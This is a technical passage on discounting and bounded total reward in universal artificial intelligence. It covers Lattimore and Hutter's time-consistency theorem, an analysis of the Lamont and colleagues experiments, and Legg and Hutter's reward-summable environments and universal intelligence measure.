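
All of these sequences are time-consistent. To show exactly which rules are, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, let the agent use a completely new set of weights in every cycle. Write d(k, t) for the weight that it gives to cycle t when it is in cycle k. They prove that the agent's plans stay the same in all environments exactly when, for each k, there is a positive constant αₖ such that

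d(k, t) = αₖ · d(1, t) for every t from k onwards.

In words, the weights that the agent uses later must be its original weights multiplied by a common factor.

If the weights are proportional, the agent ranks policies in the same order at every age, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number multiplies every policy's value by that number. If they are not proportional, then for some pair of cycles the ratio of the later weight to the earlier one changes as the agent ages, say from 0.5 in cycle 1 to 0.7 in cycle k. Suppose the agent must choose between a reward of 0.6 in the earlier cycle of the pair and a reward of 1 in the later one. In cycle 1 it plans to take the 0.6, because the later reward is worth only 0.5 relative to the earlier cycle. In cycle k the later reward is worth 0.7, so the agent now prefers to wait. Any reward between the two ratios, in place of the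 0.6, produces such a reversal.

Under the theorem, the designer can choose any pattern of growth for the horizon, as long as the designer fixes the whole sequence of weights at the start. Switching to flatter weights later would cause the same reversals as raising γ with age.

Hyperbolic discounting, a common model of human choice in economics, breaks the condition. It gives a reward d cycles away the weight 1/(1 + κd), where a larger κ means less patience, and applies the same rule at every age. Lattimore and Hutter mention that many people would rather have 50 dollars in three years and three weeks than 20 dollars in three years, but would rather have 20 dollars now than 50 in three weeks. With one cycle per week and κ = 1, hyperbolic weights reproduce both preferences:

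- Three years (156 weeks) ahead, the 20 dollars are worth 20/157, or about 0.13, and the 50 dollars are worth 50/160, or about 0.31.
- When the 20 dollars are available at once they are worth 20, and the 50 dollars are worth 50/4 = 12.5.

For almost three years, the agent therefore intends to wait for the 50 dollars. One week before the 20 dollars become available, the two options have the same discounted value, 20/2 = 50/5 = 10, and a week later the agent takes the 20 dollars.

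An agent with quadratic weights also treats the two choices differently, but it doesn't change its mind. In cycle 1 it takes 20 dollars rather than 50 in cycle 4, because the weight of cycle 4 is only 0.1 times that of cycle 1. From cycle 5 onwards it would wait the three weeks. In cycle 1 it already plans to wait if it gets the choice in cycle 157, and in cycle 157 it does. So age can change which delays the agent accepts without making its plans inconsistent.

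An agent that knows its weights are inconsistent can plan around its own future choices. Lattimore and Hutter treat the agent in each cycle as a separate player in a game, with its own weights, and look for a policy from which no player gains by deviating alone (a subgame-perfect equilibrium). In their example, the agent can take a reward of 4 at once or continue. By its present weights, taking the 4 gives a total of 8, while continuing gives 9 if the agent then chooses patiently. But in the next cycle its new weights will lead it to choose a quicker reward, which lowers the total to 5, so it should take the 4.

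Lattimore and Hutter prove that such an equilibrium always exists under their assumptions, but it need not be unique. The earlier agent, which weighs the current and next rewards equally and ignores the rest, never collects in the waiting environment. If it instead reasons about its future choices, it has two equilibria. In one it collects in odd cycles and gets 1/2 in cycle 1, and in the other it collects in even cycles and gets 2/3 in cycle 2. The definition of equilibrium doesn't determine which one the agent should follow, and Lattimore and Hutter count this as another reason to use time-consistent weights.

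### Experiments with three discounts

In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) tested geometric, hyperbolic and power discounts on a simulated agent. They used AIXIjs, a browser-based platform for small experiments with agents related to AIXI, which Aslanides had built for his master's thesis (*AIXIJS*, 2016). The agent knew the environment from the start, so differences in behaviour could not come from differences in learning. It planned by Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of actions by sampling possible futures instead of calculating all of them.

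The environment was a chain with two actions. One action gave an immediate reward of 4 and returned the agent to the start of the chain. The other moved the agent one step along the chain and gave no reward, except on the sixth consecutive step, which gave 1,000. Over 200 cycles, an agent that always took the small reward got 792, and an agent that always went for the large one got 33,000.

With geometric discounting, the agent took only the small reward for discount factors up to 0.4 and always pursued the large one for factors of 0.6 and above. At 0.5 it switched erratically between the two. With power discounting at β = 1.01, it took the small reward for about 100 cycles, then began to collect the large one occasionally, and finally pursued it every time. Its total reward was 15,412. Lamont and colleagues compared each action with the plan the agent had made one cycle earlier and detected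 no inconsistent actions under either discount.

For hyperbolic discounting, the experimenters varied κ from 1 to 3 in steps of 0.2. At κ = 1.8, the agent planned in each of the 200 cycles to take the small reward once more and then start along the chain, so it never started. At lower values of κ it took the small reward and planned to keep doing so, and at higher values it went for the large reward every time.

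The results for time consistency agree with the theory. Lamont and colleagues also present the power-discounting run as showing a growing horizon, but their printed formulas don't support this second claim. At β = 1.01 the half-weight horizon is about 2¹⁰⁰ times the agent's age, so the agent should be far-sighted from the beginning. In cycle 1, the large reward, which takes six cycles to reach, has a weighted value of about 164, whereas six small rewards together are worth about 10. A planner that calculated these values exactly would start along the chain immediately.

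The hyperbolic results do not follow from the formula either. At every tested κ, the large reward is worth at least 62 and the six small ones less than 10. A planner that looks 10 cycles ahead, as this one did, procrastinates only if κ is above about 8. At κ = 10, taking one small reward before starting gives about 20.4, compared with 19.7 for starting immediately. A larger κ should also make the agent less patient, but in the experiment the agent went for the large reward only at the larger values.

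The sampling may explain some of this. Lamont and colleagues had to use 100,000 search samples for power discounting instead of 10,000, because the weights become so small that the search has trouble distinguishing good actions from bad ones. The program may also have differed from the printed formulas. In either case, the experiment is better evidence of how sensitive an approximate planner is to its settings than of how power discounting works.

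A less generous reward would show the growing horizon more clearly. With quadratic weights, suppose the sixth step pays L instead of 1,000. In cycle k the six small rewards together are worth 4 · (1/k − 1/(k+6)), or 24/(k(k+6)), and the large one is worth L/((k+5)(k+6)). The large reward is worth more when

L · k > 24(k + 5).

For L = 30, the inequality becomes k > 20. The agent should therefore value six steps along the chain less than six small rewards through cycle 19, equally in cycle 20, and more from cycle 21 on. For L = 1,000, the inequality already holds in cycle 1.

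### Discounted value and average reward

The long-run average was an unsatisfactory goal because no finite stretch of rewards affects it and it may never converge. But Hutter relates it to discounted value by comparing the average reward over the first m cycles, as m grows, with the normalised discounted value of the rewards from cycle k onwards, as k grows. His main theorem is that if both converge, their limits are equal. This holds for any stream of rewards between 0 and 1 and any discount sequence whose weights never increase.

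How fast the horizon grows determines whether the existence of one limit implies the existence of the other. Hutter measures the horizon by the ratio Γₖ/γₖ, the remaining weight divided by the current one, which is k + 1 for the quadratic weights and 1/(1 − γ) for geometric ones. If this ratio grows at least in proportion to k, the discounted value converges whenever the average does. The converse holds if the ratio grows at most in proportion to k. Power discounting meets both conditions, so either both limits exist or neither does.

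Three streams of ones and zeros show the differences. In each, runs of ones alternate with runs of zeros, starting with a one.

| Lengths of the runs | Long-run average | Geometric value, γ = 0.95 | Quadratic value | Near-harmonic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, … | 1/2 | swings between 0.49 and 0.51 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, … | 1/2 | swings between nearly 0 and nearly 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
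| 1, 2, 4, 8, … | swings between 1/3 and 2/3 | swings between nearly 0 and nearly 1 | swings between 1/3 and 2/3 | 1/2 |

In the second stream, the runs eventually become much longer than the geometric agent's horizon, so at the start of a run nearly all of the agent's remaining weight falls on a single run of ones or zeros. But the runs grow much more slowly than the agent's age, so a horizon proportional to age covers more and more of them, and the ones and zeros balance out. In the third stream, each run is about as long as everything before it, so only a horizon that grows faster than age covers enough runs to balance them.

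Hutter's proof for fast-growing horizons rewrites the discounted value as a weighted combination of averages, which gives an explicit error bound. If every average from some point on lies within δ of its limit, then the discounted value after that point lies within (1 + 2kγₖ/Γₖ) · δ of the same limit. For quadratic weights, kγₖ/Γₖ = k/(k+1), so the error is always less than 3δ. For geometric weights, kγₖ/Γₖ = (1 − γ)k, which grows without limit, so the bound eventually becomes too loose to be useful.

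The theorems compare two ways of valuing the same reward stream. They do not imply that an agent that maximises discounted value also obtains the highest possible average, since agents with different weights choose different actions and so receive different streams. The quadratic value tends to the long-run average whenever that average exists, but it also gives weight to earlier cycles, so the two goals are not interchangeable. For example, a policy that earns nothing for a million cycles and 1 per cycle from then on has a long-run average of 1, while its quadratic value rises from about one millionth in cycle 1 to 1 as the agent ages.

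### The exponent and the starting point of the clock

Hutter favors quadratic weights because they require no artificial time-scale, unlike a lifetime m or a factor γ. He adds that people of age k usually do not plan for much more than the next k years. The time-scale argument has some merit. If a designer makes each cycle half as long, an agent of a given age in seconds has lived twice as many cycles and looks twice as many cycles ahead, so its horizon in seconds stays the same. With a geometric discount, the designer would have to choose a new γ to keep the horizon unchanged.

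The exponent β still has to be chosen. Every β above 1 makes the horizon proportional to age, and neither time consistency nor Hutter's theorems give a reason to prefer β = 2 to β = 1.5, which triples the half-weight horizon. A near-harmonic sequence is also time consistent, and its horizon in cycle 1,000 is about a million cycles. The comparison with human planning suggests a horizon roughly equal to age, but this observation about people gives no reason for a universal agent to plan the same way.

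The designer also has to choose an offset s, which sets where the count of cycles starts. With the weights 1/((k+s)(k+s+1)), the remaining weight at cycle k is 1/(k+s) and the half-weight horizon is k + s. The plain quadratic sequence has s = 0 and puts half of the agent's total weight on its first reward, when it knows almost nothing about its environment. Choosing s = 999 gives the agent a horizon of 1,000 cycles from the start. Like γ, s is a time-scale that the designer has to pick, but γ fixes the horizon permanently, while the influence of s fades. By cycle one million, s = 999 lengthens the horizon by only 0.1 percent.

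It may not be obvious which cycle is an artificial agent's first. A designer could count from the beginning of training, from the first day of use or from the latest restart. If a restart sets the count back to 1 after a million cycles, the agent keeps all its knowledge, but its half-weight horizon falls from a million cycles to one. Its new weights are not proportional to the old ones, so by Lattimore and Hutter's theorem it may abandon plans it made before the restart.

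## What does it mean to require that total reward be bounded?

A designer who uses a discount sequence must choose a factor γ, an exponent or a starting point for the clock. Legg and Hutter avoid this choice by leaving the rewards unweighted and restricting the environments instead.

### The two jobs of discounting

According to Legg and Hutter, discounting in the formula for value keeps the sum of infinitely many rewards finite and sets the agent's temporal preference by weighting some cycles more than others. Setting this preference introduces a free parameter. They considered quadratic weights to avoid this parameter, but found a bound on total reward simpler and more general.

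An environment is reward-summable if its rewards, added up without any weights, never exceed 1, whatever the agent does. Since no reward is negative, the running total never falls, and a total that never falls and never passes 1 must converge. The value of a policy π in an environment μ is then a plain expected sum:

V(π, μ) = E[r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …] ≤ 1.

The bound therefore does the first job without a parameter. The environment does the second by determining how much reward is available in each cycle.

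*A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2006) illustrates the difference with two agents that choose between an action that always earns 1 and another that always earns 0. The first agent chooses at random in every cycle. The second takes the action that earns 0 for 100 cycles, the action that earns 1 for the next 4,900, and then chooses at random. On average, the first agent leads 50 to 0 after 100 cycles, the second leads 4,900 to 2,500 after 5,000 cycles, and both earn 1/2 per cycle in the long run. As with the steady agent and the exploring one, the ranking depends on the temporal preference.

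This environment is not reward-summable, because an agent can collect 1 forever. Suppose we change it so that the rewarding action earns (1 − γ)γᵏ⁻¹ in cycle k. These amounts add up to 1. The first agent's value is now 1/2 for any γ, and the second agent's is

γ¹⁰⁰ − ½γ⁵⁰⁰⁰.

This is about 0.37 with γ = 0.99, so the first agent is better, and about 0.90 with γ = 0.999, so the second is better. Discounting the original rewards geometrically would give the same numbers, but here γ is part of the environment. Both versions of the environment are reward-summable, so a measure that covers all reward-summable environments includes both, and nobody has to choose between them.

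Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, concludes that the class of reward-summable environments in effect represents every possible temporal preference, but this needs some qualification. For each task, the class includes a version with every computable reward schedule that totals at most 1. It has no version for the universal discount, because no program can compute the weights, or for an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward, because that average is 0 whenever the total is finite. Some reward-summable environments also represent preferences that no discount sequence can, such as an environment that gives a reward of 1 for the agent's first win at chess, whenever it comes, and nothing after that.

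### The universal intelligence measure

Legg and Hutter wanted the bound for a definition of intelligence. Informally, they take intelligence to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The universal intelligence of a policy π, written Υ(π), makes this precise:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable reward-summable environments μ. The rewards define the goals, the value V measures how well the agent achieves them, and the sum covers the range of environments. The weights 2^(−K(μ)) are the starting weights of the universal mixture. Some such weights are necessary, because infinitely many environments cannot all have the same positive weight and a finite sum.

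Since each value is at most 1 and the weights add up to at most 1, Υ lies between 0 and 1. Legg points out that Υ(π) equals the value of π in the universal mixture of these environments, because a policy's expected value in a mixture is the weighted sum of its expected values in the component environments. If a best policy exists, an agent that maximises Υ is therefore a universal agent that adds up its rewards without discounting.

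The limit on total reward need not be 1. If it were 10, dividing every reward by 10 would bring it down to 1 without changing any comparison between agents. But all environments must share the same limit. If the class allowed any environment with a finite total, however large, it would include one that gives a reward of 1 in each of its first 2¹⁰⁰⁰ cycles. This environment is easy to describe. Even if its description took 100 bits, it could add 2⁹⁰⁰ to an agent's score and outweigh almost everything else.

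The measure favours breadth over skill at a single hard task. Legg compares Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, with an agent that can only learn to predict the sequences 0000… and 1111…. Deep Blue gets the lower score, because chess takes far more bits to describe than a constant sequence and Deep Blue can do nothing else. Legg admits this is counterintuitive, but notes that it only happens with very specialised machines, since any person who can play chess can also predict a row of zeros.

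Without γ, the trade-off between near and distant reward depends on the weights 2^(−K(μ)), and so on the choice of universal machine that defines K. For example, consider only the two versions of the earlier environment, with γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.999. If the second version takes one more bit to describe than the first, it has half the weight. In units of the first version's weight, the random agent then scores 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, and the agent that starts late scores 0.37 + 0.45 = 0.82. If the second version takes two more bits, the random agent scores higher, 0.63 to 0.59. Changing the universal machine can easily change the difference in description length by one bit, which is enough to reverse the ranking.

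Legg expects that changing the machine will matter little for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine is simple, and he suggests limiting the machine's complexity. This would rule out contrived machines, but the weighting of near and distant reward would still depend on a convention about programming languages. That convention is at least general, and nobody chose it with a particular time-scale in mind.

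### The alternating-action environment

One of Legg and Hutter's examples of a reward-summable environment has two actions, up and down, and no observations apart from the reward. In cycle k the agent gets 2^(−k) if its action differs from its previous one, and 0 otherwise. The best policy is to alternate. In Legg's version the agent acts first, so the first possible reward comes in cycle 2, and an agent that always alternates collects

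1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2.

In the 2007 version, the environment moves first, which delays the rewards by one cycle and reduces the total to 1/4. An environment still qualifies if its total reward is less than the bound of 1.

An agent that acts at random changes its action half the time, so its value in Legg's version is 1/4. Legg and Hutter use the environment to compare two simple learners. The first keeps a table of the average reward that has followed each action. With probability 0.9 it takes the action with the best average, and otherwise it acts at random. Its table leaves out the previous action, on which the reward depends. After earning a reward by switching from up to down, for example, it tends to repeat down, which earns nothing. If it starts with both averages at 0 and breaks ties at random, its value is about 0.18, lower than the random agent's. Legg and Hutter claim only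 that this learner does better than random in almost all environments, and this environment is an exception.

The second learner's table also records the last two actions, which is enough for the learner to discover the pattern. But Legg and Hutter have the table record the last two rewards too. Taken literally, this would handicap the learner, because no positive reward ever occurs twice and so it would rarely find a matching entry.

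The task is only to alternate actions, which gives no reason to reward early cycles more than late ones. Legg explains that he made the reward 2^(−k) to satisfy the bound. Other schedules would also satisfy it, but a slow learner would fare very differently under them. The table compares an agent that alternates from the start with one that repeats the same action for the first 10 cycles and then alternates.

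| Reward for changing action in cycle k | Alternating from the start | Alternating from cycle 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 2^(−k) | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 1/(k(k+1)) | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| 1/99 up to cycle 100, then 0 | 1 | 0.91 |

With Legg and Hutter's schedule, the slow learner loses 99.8 percent of the available reward, even though it alternates correctly forever after the first 10 cycles. With the last schedule, it loses only 9 percent. Choosing an environment's reward schedule is therefore the same kind of decision as choosing a discount sequence. The measure includes all three environments, so it does not depend on any one such choice.

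The halving rewards also require infinitely many different reward levels. In their 2006 paper, Legg and Hutter allow only finitely many levels. This makes the bound much stricter, because if the smallest positive reward is 0.01, no agent can receive more than 100 positive rewards. The alternating-action environment would not qualify. The 2007 paper describes the set of percepts as finite, but in this example it allows the reward to be any fraction between 0 and 1.

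### From the 2006 paper to later work

The measure grew out of Hutter's theory of AIXI, which already included a way of ranking agents by intelligence. Legg and Hutter presented a first sketch of the measure as a conference poster in 2005. Their 2006 paper contains the whole argument for the bound, from the two purposes of discounting to a reply to the main objection. Their 2007 paper repeats the argument at greater length and adds the alternating-action environment.

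Both papers name AIXI as the agent with the highest possible universal intelligence. This is not quite right for AIXI as usually defined, because that agent either discounts its rewards or counts them only up to the end of a fixed lifetime. Suppose it has learned that it can take a single reward, either 0.3 now or 0.5 in 20 cycles. Waiting gives the larger plain sum, but with γ = 0.95 the later reward is worth only 0.18 to AIXI, so it takes the 0.3 and scores lower on the measure. In effect, AIXI discounts rewards that the environment has already adjusted for timing.

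In his thesis, Legg corrects the claim. He writes that the agent that maximises the measure is a modified AIXI that does not discount and considers only environments with bounded total reward. Earlier in the thesis, he defines AIXI itself with an unspecified discount sequence, and calls this the more conventional approach.

Later work on AIXI, including papers by Leike and by Lamont and colleagues, has largely followed that convention. In 2026, Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter and Legg, still left open which scheme to use for endless tasks. The bound on total reward has remained mainly a part of the measure of intelligence.

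*Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (Alexander, Du, Hutter and colleagues, 2023) uses a modified version of the bound. The paper studies how combining several agents into one affects measures like Υ. If a lottery picks one of the agents at the start and that agent acts throughout, the expected score is the weighted average of the agents' scores. The paper proves that a single policy can achieve exactly this average. Like Legg and Hutter, it leaves any discounting to the environments.

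However, Alexander and colleagues allow rewards between −1 and 1, so the running total can fall as well as rise and may never settle. If the rewards are −1, 1, −1, 1 and so on, the total switches forever between −1 and 0. They therefore require that the expected total converge for every agent and lie between −1 and 1.

Limiting the expected total is a weaker condition than limiting every possible total. Suppose an environment gives a reward of 1 in cycle k with probability 2^(−k), and otherwise 0. The expected total is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, so the environment passes the 2023 test. But it fails Legg and Hutter's test, because with probability 1/8 the agent gets a reward in both of the first two cycles, which brings the total to at least 2. The weaker condition also removes the difficulty with reward levels. An environment whose only rewards are 0 and 1 can give 1 with probability 2^(−k)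 for each change of action, and an alternating agent then has the same expected total as before.

### Whether the bound is realistic

Legg and Hutter discuss an objection to this requirement. A game such as chess can easily have a limit on its total reward, but there seems to be no reason why total reward should be limited when the environment is the whole universe in which the agent lives.

Legg and Hutter reply that the universe contains no rewards. A reward is an interpretation of what happens, which in humans takes place inside the body, as with the pain of touching something hot. But an agent with full control over its own rewards could give itself the maximum all the time, which they compare to taking drugs. They conclude that an accurate model would have three parts: an agent, an environment and a separate goal system that observes the environment and rewards the agent. The bound would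 then restrict only the goal system. To keep the model simple, however, they treat the goal system as part of the environment.

This answers the objection as stated, since a limit on rewards doesn't limit what can happen in the world. But anyone who builds a goal system can give out only a fixed total of reward. If that total is 1, a supervisor who gives a robot 0.001 for each good day will have none left after 1,000 good days, and from then on the robot has no reason to do one thing rather than another. To always have some reward left to give, the supervisor has to make the rewards shrink over time.

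Legg and Hutter suggest geometric or harmonic discounting as a simple way to bound total reward. This brings back the choice of a discount. The choice isn't a problem for the measure, which covers all goal systems at once, but a designer with one agent and one goal system still has to decide how fast the rewards shrink.

The online post *Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure* makes a different version of the objection, calling the bound on future reward a constraint that does not reflect reality, and "possibly an infinitely important one". (The post attributes the bound to AIXI itself, but Legg introduces it only for the measure and the modified agent.) One commenter replies that without a bound the agent might have to compare infinities. That is a good reason to restrict the rewards or their weights somehow, but not to prefer a bounded total over discounting, which also prevents infinite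 values.

The post's concern is easiest to see with a goal that has no natural limit. Suppose we want an agent to keep a lake clean, and every clean year matters equally. No reward-summable environment can give the same positive reward for each clean year forever. It can give 1/(n(n+1)) for the nth clean year, so the total after n clean years is n/(n+1). More clean years then always produce a higher total, so the agent ranks outcomes correctly when they are certain.

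It ranks gambles differently, though. Nine clean years for certain are worth 0.9, while an even chance of 99 clean years or none is worth 0.495, so the agent takes the nine years even though the gamble offers 49.5 clean years on average. No other schedule avoids this problem entirely, because once a certain outcome is worth more than 1/2, even a lake that stays clean forever can't justify a 50 percent risk of getting nothing.

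Someone who thinks an endless good future matters infinitely more than a finite one will reject this result, and they would have to reject discounting too. Any discount sequence also puts an upper limit on the weighted total, so the same reasoning applies once a guaranteed outcome is worth more than half of that limit.

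## Which environments does each choice admit?

An agent that discounts its rewards can work in any per-cycle bounded environment, where each reward lies between 0 and 1. The undiscounted total can grow without limit, because the discount weights keep the weighted sum finite. An agent that adds up its rewards without weights needs an environment from the narrower reward-summable class, where the total reward is also bounded. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) uses the per-cycle bound even for Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence.

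Every reward-summable environment is also per-cycle bounded, because no single reward can exceed the total when none is negative. The converse is false, since an environment that gives a reward of 1 in every cycle exceeds the limit on total reward in cycle 2, and dividing the rewards by a fixed number only delays this. Even steadily shrinking rewards can exceed every limit. If the reward in cycle k is 1/k, the total passes 1 in cycle 2 and 10 in cycle 12,367, and it grows without bound. If the reward is 1/k², the total is about 1.64, so multiplying each reward by 0.6 makes the environment reward-summable.

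The coin game that Legg and Hutter use to introduce their model is also outside the class, since a player who guesses right twice has already earned 2 dollars. An endless series of chess games with a reward of 1 for each win is outside it too.

### Turning discounted rewards into a bounded total

The plain-sum theory can recover these environments by changing their rewards. Take any per-cycle bounded environment and any discount sequence. Wherever the environment gives the reward rₜ, let a new environment give

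r′ₜ = wₜ · rₜ, where wₜ = γₜ/Γ₁.

The weights wₜ add up to 1 and no rₜ exceeds 1, so the new rewards never total more than 1. A policy's expected total in the new environment, E[w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …], equals its normalised discounted value in the old one. The two agents also agree at later cycles, because the expected sum of the new rewards still to come at cycle t is Γₜ/Γ₁ times the normalised discounted value from that cycle, and this factor is the same for every policy.

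With quadratic weights, for example, a right guess in cycle k of the coin game earns 1/(k(k+1)) dollars instead of 1 dollar. If the coins are fair, the expected total is 1/2 for always guessing 1 and 1/4 for always guessing 2, the same as the normalised values of the original game.

The agent now sees different rewards, such as 1/110 for a right guess in cycle 10. A policy written for the old game must divide each reward by wₜ before using it, which it can do because the history shows which cycle it is. If some weights are 0, as with a finite lifetime, the new environment must include the old reward in the observation. Legg and Hutter also require rewards to be rational, which rules out dividing the weights 1/k² by their sum, π²/6. Dividing by 2 instead keeps the total below 1 and multiplies every policy's value by the same number.

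The change adds little complexity. A program for the new environment consists of the program for the old one, a program for the weights and a short routine that multiplies them, so

K(new) ≤ K(old) + K(weights) + a constant.

If the discount weights and the routine take 30 bits to describe, the new environment has at least about a billionth of the old one's weight in the mixture. That fraction is small, but the same bound holds for every environment, however complex. The discount weights must be computable, which again rules out the universal discount.

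### What no discount sequence can reproduce

Some reward-summable environments are already translations of this kind. In an example from Legg and Hutter, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest in cycle k for a reward of 2^(−k−4) or climb for no reward. After climbing, it slides down in the next cycle, whatever it does, and a slide in cycle k earns 2^(−k). Dividing each reward in cycle k by 2^(−k) gives a game with constant rewards of 1/16 for resting, 0 for climbing and 1 for sliding. The original is this game with a discount factor of 1/2. If the agent acts first, always resting gives a total reward of 1/16, and always climbing gives 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3.

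Let Mₜ be the largest reward that the environment can give in cycle t. No reward may exceed 1 after dividing by the weights and rescaling, so some fixed multiple of γₜ must be at least Mₜ in every cycle. A discount sequence with this property exists, and the division is possible, exactly when M₁ + M₂ + M₃ + … is finite. For the slide, Mₜ is 2^(−t) after the first cycle, so the sum is finite.

Suppose the agent can claim a single prize of 1 in any cycle it chooses, after which it gets nothing more. The total never exceeds 1, so the environment is reward-summable. But Mₜ is 1 in every cycle, so the sum of Mₜ over all cycles is infinite. For a discounting agent to value the prize equally in all cycles, the prize would have to grow in proportion to 1/γₜ. With γ = 0.95, the prize in cycle 100 would have to be about 160 times the prize in cycle 1. Since 1/γₜ grows without limit, no rescaling can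 keep all the prizes at or below 1.

Assigning different rewards to the histories does not help either. If two policies act alike for the first t cycles, their normalised discounted values differ by at most Γₜ₊₁/Γ₁, the share of the weight remaining. Suppose some assignment of rewards between 0 and 1 gave every policy that claims the prize the same value v. The policy that never claims acts like the policy "claim in cycle t + 1" for the first t cycles, so its value is within Γₜ₊₁/Γ₁ of v. Since this holds for every t and Γₜ₊₁ tends to 0, the value of never claiming must also be v. The discounting agent would then be indifferent between getting the prize and never getting it, while the plain sum gives these outcomes 1 and 0. So no discount sequence can reproduce the plain sum's ranking of the policies.

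The per-cycle bounded class is therefore the larger set of environments. But an agent with a fixed discount sequence applies the same temporal preference to all of them. The reward-summable class contains a translated copy of each per-cycle bounded environment for every computable discount sequence. It also contains environments, like the prize, that are not translations of any per-cycle bounded environment.

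### "Never more than 1" and "at most 1 on average"

Legg and Hutter write that the total reward "can never exceed 1", but their formula bounds only its expected value at 1. Later authors have read the condition both ways. *A Measure of Explanatory Effectiveness* (2023) takes the sum of rewards to be always less than one, which, read literally, excludes even a total of exactly 1. Insa Cabrera (2011), in *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, requires only that the expected total be at most 1 for every policy. Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, also limit only the expected total, and Alexander and colleagues used the same condition in 2023.

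The readings differ on games that end at random. Suppose a game gives 0.05 in every cycle and has a 5 percent chance of ending after each one. The expected total is

0.05 · (1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + …) = 1,

so the game satisfies the bound on the expected total. But it reaches a 21st cycle with a probability of about 36 percent, and the total is then 1.05. The strict bound therefore excludes the game. It would also exclude a version with a smaller payment, because whatever the fixed amount, the game has some chance of lasting long enough to break the limit.

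If the payment depends on what the agent does, and is 0.05 · rₜ in cycle t, the expected total becomes

0.05 · (E[r₁] + 0.95 · E[r₂] + 0.95² · E[r₃] + …),

where the expectations are for a game that is still going. This is the normalised value under geometric discounting with γ = 0.95. A constant risk of ending thus acts as a geometric discount, although the agent only adds up its rewards. An agent still playing after 1,000 cycles has the same prospects as in cycle 1, whereas under the strict bound it could never receive more than 1 minus what it had already collected. The earlier supervisor, who ran out of reward after 1,000 good days, could go on paying 0.001 per good day under the looser bound if the robot had a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of shutting down for good.

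When the agent discounts rewards and the interaction may also end, the two effects multiply. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give an example with the discount weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. One action safely earns 1 per cycle. The other earns 2, but each time the agent takes it, the interaction ends with probability 1/2 before the reward arrives. Always taking the safe action is worth 1. Always taking the risky action is worth 2 · (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3, because each cycle multiplies the reward by 1/2 for the discount and by 1/2 for survival. (Halving all the rewards would bring them into the range from 0 to 1.) Without the discount, this environment would break both bounds, because a risk of ending limits the expected total only if the agent cannot avoid it, and here the safe action earns 1 per cycle forever.

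| Environment | Each reward at most 1 | Total never above 1 | Expected total at most 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in every cycle | yes | no | no |
| 1/k in cycle k | yes | no | no |
| 1/(k(k+1)) in cycle k | yes | yes | yes |
| One prize of 1, in any cycle the agent chooses | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.05 per cycle, with a 5 percent chance of ending after each | yes | no | yes |

A small change makes the random game satisfy the strict bound too. The game can give a single reward of rₜ when it ends, where t is the last cycle, instead of giving 0.05 · rₜ in every cycle. Cycle t is the last one with probability 0.05 · 0.95^(t−1), so each policy's expected total stays the same. The actual total never exceeds 1.

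This works for any discount sequence. The environment draws a final cycle T at random, with probability wₜ for cycle t, and gives reward only for that cycle. Each observation shows the reward the agent would receive if that cycle were the final one. If the interaction is still going at cycle t, the probability that cycle s will be the final one is γₛ/Γₜ. The agent's expected reward at that point therefore equals its normalised discounted value.

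### Finitely many reward values

The random final cycle also solves the earlier problem that the strict bound allows only finitely many positive rewards when there are finitely many reward values. Legg and Hutter's example has three percepts: "cold" with reward 0, "warm" with reward 1 and "hot" with reward 0.3. A reward-summable environment can then be warm once or hot three times, after which it must stay cold forever.

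The slide and the alternating-action environment both use infinitely many reward values, which is inconsistent with the finite set of percepts in the same paper. Translating an environment by multiplying its rewards by wₜ also needs infinitely many values if infinitely many of the weights are positive.

The looser bound avoids the problem, but a random final cycle also avoids it while keeping the strict bound. For example, the alternating-action environment could end at cycle T with probability 2^(−T) and give a reward of 1 if the agent changes its action in that final cycle. An agent that always alternates then has an expected total reward of 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2, as before, and the only rewards are 0 and 1.

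The values are the same, but the learning problem is different. In the original environment, the agent gets a small reward each time it changes its action, so it can find the pattern by trial and error. In the new one, it gets at most one reward in its life, so it has to learn from the observations instead. It cannot test by experience whether they indicate the reward in the final cycle. A universal agent would have to judge this by how simple the possible explanations are.

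### Checking the bound and enforcing it

No algorithm can tell in general whether an environment program satisfies the bound. For any program p, we can write an environment that runs p for one more step in each cycle. It gives no reward while p is running and a reward of 1 in every cycle after p halts, so it satisfies the bound exactly if p never halts. An algorithm that could check the bound for every environment program would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. This environment is deterministic, so the argument also applies to the expected total.

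If this environment ever gives a total reward above 1, we can find out by searching through its histories, starting with the shortest. But no finite search can confirm that a program will always stay within this bound, and no algorithm can list all the programs that do. If one could, we could run it alongside the search for violations until one of the two produced the program in question, which would again solve the halting problem.

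The mixture is a sum over environments, so approximating it requires being able to list them. Insa Cabrera notes that the measure assumes a class of environments that an algorithm can list. The list needs only one program for each environment, not every program that obeys the bound on total reward. We can produce such a list by enforcing the bound on each program instead of checking whether the program obeys it.

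An environment can be represented as a program that may draw random numbers and that prints a percept in each cycle. A short routine wrapped around the program tracks the remaining reward u, which starts at 1. When the program is about to give reward r, the routine outputs the smaller of r and u and subtracts that amount from u, so the total never exceeds 1. If the program would have stayed within this bound anyway, the routine changes nothing. Applying the routine to every program therefore gives a list of all the reward-summable environments that programs can specify, and no others. The routine adds only a fixed number of bits to each program.

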